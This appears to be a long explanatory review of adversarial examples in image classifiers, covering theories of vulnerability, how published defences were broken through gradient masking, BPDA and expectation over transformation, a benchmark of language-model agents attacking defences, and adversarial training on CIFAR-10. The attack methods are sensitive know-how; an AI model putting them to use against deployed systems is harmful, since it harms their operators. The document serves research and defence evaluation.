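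They then proved that an accurate and fully robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated in this way. It assigns each image to the class that contains the closest image. Suppose an attacker shifts every value in a picture of a cat by up to 8 levels. The altered picture is at most 8 levels from the original cat picture and at least 54 − 8 = 46 levels from a picture of anything else, so the classifier still labels it "cat". The same reasoning works for any budget below 27 levels, which is more than three times the usual budget of 8.

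This proof offers limited reassurance. Its classifier requires access to every image in each class, including ones nobody has taken yet, while a real network is trained on only 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues concede that the classes may come closer together in unlimited data, though they expect such cases to be rare. Large ℓ∞ distances are also easy to reach, since two pictures are 54 levels apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by that much.

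The measurement refutes the idea that the CIFAR-10 images themselves make robustness impossible at 8/255, but it shows little about how hard a robust classifier is to learn. One network that Yang and colleagues trained on attacked images was 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the cause lies in the training data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether that pattern is ears and tails or a faint texture that people overlook. If an attacker can reverse the texture with a tiny change, a network that relies on it will give the wrong answer.

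In their terms, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they define:

- useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- robust: the average is still above zero when an attacker picks the worst permitted change to each image

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but an attacker can break or reverse its link with the label. To show that such features exist in CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues tried to train a network on nothing else:

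1. They trained an ordinary network on the normal training set.
2. For each training image, they chose a wrong label. In one version they picked it at random, and in another they always took the next class in the list, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to make the ordinary network output that wrong label, with a straight-line budget of 0.5.
4. They stored the altered image under the wrong label. To a person it looked like a normal picture of a cat that someone had mislabelled.
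5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images only.
6. They tested the new network on the normal test set, with the correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with the fixed shift. A network trained on the normal data scored 95.3%, and guessing gives 10%. The 43.7% is more surprising because the visible content in that version is misleading, with every picture that looks like a cat labelled "deer". A network that had learned to recognise cats by their shape would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The new network must have learned something else from the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

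The researchers also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They took a network trained to resist attack and rebuilt each image to match what that network computes from the original in its second-to-last layer. They started each rebuild from a different, randomly chosen picture, so that anything the robust network ignores would be unrelated to the label. A new network with ordinary training on the rebuilt images classified 85.4% of unaltered test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attack could move each image a straight-line distance of up to 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. When the limit was raised to 0.5, the network trained on rebuilt images still scored 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for the robust network used to rebuild them. Changing only the data restored some of the robustness, so the training method cannot be the only reason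 ordinary networks lack it.

This explanation also covers why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up similar faint patterns, and a change that reverses those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the mislabelled images with the fixed shift. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those images.

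### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, including *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019). Gabriel Goh tested whether the attack had added some visible content to the mislabelled images by training a simple linear classifier that could use only robust features. Trained on the randomly labelled images, it scored 23.5% on the normal test set, so part of the 63.3% probably doesn't come from hidden patterns. Trained on the images with the fixed label shift, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance and gives no reason to discount the 43.7%.

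Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, until it was 63.1% accurate, and had it label the whole training set. He kept only the 18,768 images that it got wrong and trained a new network on them, using those wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the new network partly copies it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but reply that such copying could produce an accurate network only if the first network's features were already useful.

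*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) was the most damaging reply. Nakkiran changed the attack so that it pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping ten other networks on the right one. The resulting images fooled the chosen network almost every time but rarely fooled a newly trained one. He then repeated the experiment with the fixed shift. In the table, "shifted labels" means the normal test set with each label moved along by one class, as in training. A high score on these labels shows that the network learned from the visible content. All figures are percentages.

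| Attack and budget | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, straight-line | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's attack, straight-line | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

A network therefore has at least two kinds of weak spot. Some adversarial examples use patterns that occur in real photographs, and others exploit accidents of one particular network. In the row for PGD with the ℓ∞ budget (here the usual 8/255), Nakkiran's network, trained on the shifted images, followed the visible content more than the hidden patterns, by 40.4% to 23.7%. This weakens the claim in Engstrom and colleagues' reply that such networks follow the hidden patterns more. With the straight-line budget, the hidden patterns came out slightly ahead, so the preference seems to depend on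 the attack.

Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule still classifies the images correctly after pixel changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A network was robust early in training, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even for untrained image networks with random weights.

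Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs, and that fixing every bug would still leave the useful but fragile patterns. This is a fair defence, but a weaker claim than the title of their original paper. They also used Nakkiran's result to support their explanation of transfer, since a new network could learn nothing useful from the images that did not transfer, as that explanation implies.

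### Too many features in too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues describe what a network learns but not how it stores that information. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. To represent 100 concepts, the network can use directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that activating one concept slightly activates the others.

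Interference between concepts does little harm on ordinary images because few concepts are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 100 concepts each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05. Raising all of them by 0.1 raises the "cat" reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although no single concept contributes more than 0.005. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels rather than to concepts inside the network.

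Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* with small models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features such a model packs in. They trained 30 models with different rarities, and vulnerability mostly rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped where the models stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Training on attacked inputs reduced the packing.

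Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a realistic network. Nobody can measure superposition directly in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the network's internal activity from a small number of active features, assuming that more superposition makes this harder. The rebuilding error was smaller for more robust networks. A fairly obvious alternative explanation is that a robust network may discard fine detail, which would leave less to rebuild, though Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis. PGD also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by triggering many features at once, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

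Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted that if interference causes the weakness, the best attack can be calculated from how the features overlap. In an artificial task where a model had to pick the class with the most evidence, the changes that PGD found closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

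They then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that turns "truck" into "car" also shifts the scores of the other eight classes, and they compared those shifts with the ones the overlaps predict. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer, 0.59 with five dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The explanation therefore works best for the two-dimensional network, which labelled only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues found a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they strengthened weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't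 necessary for it.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect this account to the one by Ilyas and colleagues. He used the same kind of small model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong and 70 weak. Models trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings he tested. He infers that such training removes non-robust features, and that superposition falls because fewer features remain. But the design nearly guarantees this outcome. By his formula the attacker's budget is roughly 1, and a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can wipe out any weak feature. The same result in a network trained on photographs would be stronger evidence.

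The superposition account also depends on how much real networks mix concepts. If most neurons turned out to respond mainly to one concept each, superposition would be less plausible as the main cause of adversarial examples. It would still be possible, because an attack can add up many slight overlaps and can activate combinations of concepts that ordinary inputs don't.

### Which explanations fit together

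Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Linearity explains how thousands of small changes combine, and the geometric results explain how errors can be rare yet close to almost every input. Neither explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks without a further assumption. A theorem that every image has some error near it doesn't imply that two networks share that error, and two roughly linear networks can still be sensitive in different directions.

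Non-robust features are the best-supported explanation of why attacks transfer between models. This explanation fits the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that networks trained on separate halves of the data share weaknesses. It also fits the transfer rate of only 0.8% for Nakkiran's images, which carry no such features. Stevinson and colleagues offer a second explanation. In their artificial task, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced every model into nearly the same arrangement of features. Both explanations trace the shared weakness to the data, so they may describe the same process.

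The two explanations disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues think it depends on the pattern and the attacker's budget, so a larger network would be just as exposed. Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that doesn't, so extra dimensions should help. Their artificial task cannot settle the disagreement, because every input in it is real evidence for some class and there are no fragile patterns to learn. Results on CIFAR-10 give some support to Ilyas and colleagues. Ten dimensions are enough to store its ten classes at right angles, yet ordinary networks with far more dimensions still lose all their accuracy at 8/255. Features could still interfere with each other in earlier layers, where nobody yet knows which features to look for.

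## Why did so many published defences fail?

Researchers have published hundreds of defences against adversarial examples, but few have survived testing by other researchers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that turned out to be ineffective. In most cases the adversarial examples still existed, but the designers' own attack failed to find them. A failed attack and a successful defence both produce high robust accuracy, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

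### Blocking an attack without fixing anything

The most common reason published defences failed is gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it hides the gradient information attackers use to find the network's errors but leaves those errors in place.

Suppose a designer takes an undefended network and rounds each of its ten scores to the nearest millionth. The predictions stay the same unless the top two scores nearly tie, so the old adversarial examples still work. But each rounded score is constant except at tiny jumps, so its gradient with respect to every pixel is zero almost everywhere. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so the image never leaves its random starting point. A tester who ran only PGD would conclude that the network was almost perfectly robust.

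Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use an example of this kind in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and describe two easy ways around the rounding. An attacker can delete the rounding step and attack the rest of the network. If that isn't possible, the attacker can estimate the gradient from queries, as in a black-box attack, using pixel changes large enough to move the rounded scores.

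They also found a published defence that did something similar by accident. Its code computed log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. On a computer, exp(y) can round to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the gradient can become useless. The designers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations, attacked the margin between scores instead of the cross-entropy, and reduced accuracy to below 20%. Adding restarts and separate attacks towards each wrong label reduced it to below 5%.

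### Three ways to lose the gradient, and how attackers get it back

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) traced gradient masking in published defences to three causes and developed attacks to overcome each.

One cause is a processing step with no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification, in the hope of wiping out small changes. A value of 115 becomes 128, and so does 114, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real rounding step to get the prediction but, when computing the gradient, pretends that the step returned its input unchanged. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. For a preprocessing step g and a network f, it means

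∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

If that gradient shows that the loss rises as the colour value falls, the attacker lowers the value from 115 to 113 and then to 111, which rounds to 96 instead of 128. The attacker has changed the image by 4 levels but the network's input by 32, so for this pixel the rounding has helped the attacker.

The stand-in can be any smooth function close to the real step, not just the identity, but the attacker should use it only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues also tried using it on both passes, which means attacking a slightly different network, and found this useless against one defence and many times weaker against another. The backward-only version usually needs more steps than plain PGD because its gradients are approximate.

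Randomness can also hide the gradient. Some defences resize the image by a random amount or switch off random neurons, so a single gradient is mostly noise. The counter, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ at every step:

∇ₓ E[fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

One defence randomly dropped neurons from a CIFAR-10 network. Its designers tested it with a one-step attack based on a single random draw of which neurons to drop. An attack that used ten draws at each step was enough to reduce the network's accuracy to 0%.

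The remaining cause of unusable gradients is the length of the computation. Some defences repeatedly adjust the image before classifying it, and each round multiplies the gradient by another factor. If each factor is 0.5, fifty rounds shrink the gradient to about 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, and if each is 2, they enlarge it about 10¹⁵ times. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged, or can replace it with a BPDA stand-in when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against PixelDefend, which moves each image towards a more probable picture nearby. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the BPDA attack reduced to 9%.

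Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs that a tester can look for without knowing the cause:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without the weights does better than one with them.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
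- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these can happen if the attack works properly. For example, an attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them, so having them can't make the best attack worse.

### Ten detectors, nine defences and thirteen more

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of trying to classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them.

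One detector examined the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network and caught 99% of images made with simple attacks. It caught only 81% of those made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, and it wrongly rejected 28% of unaltered images. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and detector into one system, with "adversarial" as an eleventh class, and searched for images that it would assign to the wrong one of the ten ordinary classes. The resulting images fooled both the classifier and the detector. The average change needed, measured as straight-line distance, rose from 0.169 to 0.227 but was still invisible.

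Another detector relied on a quirk of its test images. Handwritten digits in the standard set almost always have blank borders, and existing attacks put faint marks there. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, and on them this difference between genuine and adversarial images disappeared.

The next large test covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood white-box attacks, but none had been proven to. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one in part. The other two used forms of adversarial training, the one approach that has also held up in later tests.

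Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. BPDA lowered this to 30%. Adversarial training alone achieved about 50%, and the combination did worse because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find its real errors. The designers' own results contained one of the warning signs, since a black-box attack using images transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack had.

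In 2017, almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after studying the particular defence. By 2020 nearly every new paper included one, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences, using only existing tools. They shared the results with the designers, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

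Some of these attacks were simple. One group of CIFAR-10 networks, trained to disagree with each other, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a small perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size lowered that to 26%, and then raising the number of steps from 10 to 250 lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0%.

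Breaking other defences required the attacker to understand what they measured. One detector added random noise to an image and looked for unusual shifts in the network's scores. PGD images stood out because the network was too confident about them, and Carlini-Wagner images stood out because they lay so close to a decision boundary that noise pushed them back across it. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the network gave it the same scores as an ordinary photograph from another class. With averaging over the noise, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector, whose designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%, caught none of the images.

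A defence called k-winners-take-all broke gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept and the scores jump. Xiao's team used it in the network that AutoAttack scored at 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random changes to each image, and accuracy fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

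No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A fixed test such as AutoAttack therefore cannot replace adaptive attacks.

### A minus sign, and an ensemble

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, published Sabre, a defence that filters each image before a network classifies it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, noted that some of their other results were impossible. For example, they reported 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. They also reported that accuracy on a set of spoken commands rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under PGD.

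Sabre's first evaluation misused BPDA by replacing the filter's usable gradient with that of the identity function, which was much less accurate. Carlini removed the replacement, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The designers responded with new code that rounded the colour values and had a bug that made the gradient point away from adversarial examples. BPDA was appropriate for this version, and Carlini's attack succeeded on every image, although he had to train the network himself. A third release rounded inputs to eight levels, which made the gradient exactly zero and the accuracy appear to be 90%. When Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack, accuracy again fell to 0%.

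The fourth release had no rounding, and the standard PGD attack now raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini made the step size negative, which reversed every step, and accuracy fell to 4%. He does not explain why the gradients pointed the wrong way, though he suggests that retraining may have caused it. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* includes a similar demonstration, in which the same reversal lowers a classifier's accuracy from 92% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to about 5%.

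Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "ensemble everything everywhere", also from 2024, had stronger evidence behind it. It gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they started from a blank image and ran an attack towards "cat", recognisable cat features appeared, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

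In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its released code and measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 72% came from larger, unreleased networks. PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. The researchers then replaced the rule for combining predictions with a plain average and attacked that version. The resulting images lowered the original defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the randomness lowered it to 27.5%, more steps with a different loss to 11.3%, and adding a second team's attack to 10.9%. They tested only 100 images, but they repeated each measurement ten times, and the drop is far too large to be chance. Recognisable features in the gradient are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

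An earlier version of the attack had its own bug. Each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times too large. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program, which any attacker could do.

### Purification with diffusion models

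A defence called DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure adds enough noise to an image to drown out the attacker's changes, has the model remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives DiffPure's originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced the defence, argued that gradient masking did not explain its robustness, because the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did less damage than attacks that do. But this rules out only one of the five warning signs, and only for one black-box attack.

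*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found two faults in earlier tests of defences that clean the input with a diffusion model. Cleaning takes too many steps to fit in memory at once, and testers who recomputed the steps piece by piece introduced small errors into the gradients. For one defence, MimicDiffusion, the gradient was missing altogether. MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Tracing that guidance back to the pixels requires second derivatives, which standard software switches off by default.

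The other fault was to clean each attacked image only once. Cleaning is random, so an attacker whose image fails can submit it again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues had raised the same objection in *DiffHammer* (2024). Kassis and colleagues therefore cleaned each image ten times and applied two scoring rules. Under the stricter rule, the defence fails if any cleaned copy gets a wrong label. The other rule uses the majority label. The table gives the percentage of 256 CIFAR-10 images that survived attack at 8/255. The guided version also steers each cleaning step towards the input image.

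| Defence | Gradient the attacker used | All ten copies correct | Correct by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA with the identity | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | exact | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| Guided version | BPDA with the identity | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| Guided version | exact | 7.03 | 16.80 |

BPDA, the attack that broke many defences in 2018, badly overstates the robustness of defences that purify images with a diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. When BPDA computes gradients, it typically treats the defence's preprocessing as the identity function. That is a reasonable approximation for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image, but a poor one for a diffusion model, which substantially alters even a clean image.

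MimicDiffusion's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 92.67% to 25.78% when scored by majority vote over 128 cleaned copies of each image. It fell to 2.73% under the stricter rule, but that rule fails an image if even one of the 128 copies is misclassified, so the majority-vote figure is fairer. DiffPure's 39.45% suggests that cleaning with a majority vote gives some protection, though much less than DiffPure's designers measured.

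Kassis and colleagues then lowered DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%, even with majority voting, using smooth changes that alter neighbouring pixels together. The changes stay within a limit on visible difference but exceed 8/255, so this result does not test the original claim. *TARO* (2026) presents a new purification method that scored 90.10% against the same attack, while a version of DiffPure scored zero. That test averaged gradients over 20 random draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128 on CIFAR-10. An attack designed for the new method, with more draws, would be a better test.

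### What a sound test requires, and why designers skip it

The advice from those who break defences has changed little since 2018:

- State what the attacker knows and may change, and release the code and the trained weights.
- Finish the defence before designing an attack on it, and design a new attack if the defence changes.
- Attack the whole system, preprocessing included, with a loss that is highest when the attack succeeds.
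- Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
- Try at least one attack without gradients, and check that a large enough budget brings accuracy to zero.
- Count an image as lost if any of the attacks fools the network.

The last rule can greatly change a result. If two attacks each fool a different 40% of the images, either attack alone suggests 60% robust accuracy, but the network withstands both on only 20% of the images. A designer also can't assume that the attacker will give up early. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

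Designers break these rules partly because it is harder to show that no attack can succeed than to find one that does. A designer who tests a defence hard enough may also break it and have nothing to publish. Tramèr and colleagues, who break defences themselves, also blame papers like their own, which usually described only the final attack and not how the researchers had found it. Later designers therefore copied the attack without adapting it to their own defence.

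Misunderstanding also plays a part. Sabre's designers told Carlini that they had taken "adaptive" to mean choosing the most suitable existing attack for each image. They considered attacks built specifically against their defence outside the paper's scope, and they left out gradient-free attacks because they had assumed an attacker who uses gradients. Carlini replied that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them. He also faults reviewers for being more tempted by claims of near-perfect robustness than by marginal improvements. Yet GPT-4 had identified two of the impossible results when given a standard checklist and images from the Sabre paper.

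A defence can mask gradients without showing any of the five warning signs, as Athalye and colleagues cautioned when they listed them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that designers had nonetheless begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence did not mask gradients.

### Can a language model break a defence unaided?

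In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language-model defence. If AI systems could test image defences, designers could check their claims with little effort before publication. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench in March 2025 to measure how close language models were to being able to do this.

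AutoAdvExBench filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 with varied defences and public code, but could run the code from only 46 of them. Those 46 papers provide 51 real implementations, because some describe several defences and some defences have more than one version. Another 24 implementations come from a self-study course that rewrote known defences in simple code. For each implementation, a language model receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must produce altered images within the budget. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the defence's accuracy to below half of its clean accuracy. This is a much lower bar than human experts meet, since their attacks cut accuracy to near zero.

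General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that divides the task into four stages: running the defence on an image, making it differentiable, taking one gradient step, and extending that to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code. It completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, a success rate of 21%. It broke 13 of the 24 course exercises.

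Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but far fewer of the real defences (six by one count in the paper and nine by another). Old software caused much of the difficulty. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that it didn't have. Masked gradients were the other main obstacle. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the model made one up by adding up the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

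Reasoning models did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini each broke three of the real defences, possibly because they needed a different kind of agent. Neither the paper describing a defence nor a published attack helped the models when they were given it, so they probably weren't succeeding by remembering old attacks.

Later models appear to have no published scores, and these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. When the benchmark came out, Carlini and colleagues noted that agents' scores on a well-known software engineering test had risen from 4% to 55% in less than a year.

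## How far has adversarial training come on CIFAR-10, and why has it slowed?

Adversarial training means attacking a network throughout its training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. Better attacks have lowered these networks' scores by a few points, but nobody has broken the method the way testers broke gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 74%. Nearly nine tenths of that gain came before the end of 2020.

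### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights, written θ (theta), that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

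Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on a photograph of a cat and 3.0 on the worst altered version. It gives "cat" a probability of 95% on the original and 5% under attack. Another network has losses of 0.3 and 0.9, which correspond to probabilities of 74% and 41%. The first network is better by the standard of ordinary training, which minimizes loss on the original photograph, but the second is better under the min-max objective, which minimizes loss on the worst altered version.

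If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. In practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the finished network comes without a proof. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, for example 128, with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image.
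3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the altered images as fixed.
5. Move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

The fourth step treats the alteration as fixed, even though new weights would change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that a tiny change in the weights affects the maximum loss just as it would if the worst alteration stayed the same. The theorem assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, which PGD may not do, but the method works anyway. The developer still has to run a new attack for every batch because the updated network has different weak spots.

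Mądry and colleagues also found that a robust network must be much larger than one that only classifies unaltered images. The boundary between two classes must not pass through any permitted version of an image, so it needs a more complicated shape.

### TRADES: a price for clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' objective doesn't measure the network's error on unaltered images. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called TRADES, whose loss does. They split the errors under attack into two groups, images that the network gets wrong anyway and images that it gets right until an attacker changes them. Mądry and colleagues' network on the leaderboard has a total error of 55.96% under attack, with 12.86% in the first group and 43.10% in the second.

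TRADES has a separate term for each group:

min over θ of E[ L(p(x), y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of ten probabilities for the original image, and x′ is any altered version within the budget. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second rewards giving the same answer, correct or not, to every version of an image.

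The number β (beta) sets the weight on robustness. Suppose a confident network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the original image, but 60% and 40% under attack. Its two terms are 0.105 and 0.226. A more cautious network gives 70% and 30% on the original and the same answer as the first network under attack, so its terms are 0.357 and 0.022. At β = 1, the confident network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.38. At β = 6, the value Zhang's team used for their best-known network, the cautious network has the lower total, 0.49 against 1.46. A high β therefore makes a network less confident on ordinary images, but its answers change less under attack.

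### From 44% to 74%

The table lists the main advances on the RobustBench leaderboard. All the networks are WideResNets, a standard design for image classification. In the name WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is the width relative to a basic version. Accuracy figures are percentages, measured either under AutoAttack or on unaltered images.

| Date | What was new | WideResNet | Clean | Robust |
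|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on PGD images | 34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| October 2020 | Larger network, tuned training | 70-16 | 91.10 | 65.88 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, better-chosen sizes | 94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

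TRADES gained nine points of robust accuracy and lost about two points of clean accuracy on a network of the same shape, though it used a very slightly smaller perturbation budget. Later in 2019, Carmon and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy by adding unlabeled photographs. They used an ordinary classifier to predict the missing labels, then ran adversarial training on all the photographs together.

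The same team also trained a smaller network, a WideResNet-28-10, with extra photographs, and it scored 62.80% on the leaderboard. Carmon and colleagues' network is the same size, so better training accounts for roughly three of the six points gained over it in October 2020, and the larger network for the other three. Without the extra photographs, even the larger network scored only 57.20%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the current record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their network still led the leaderboard in a copy from April 2026.

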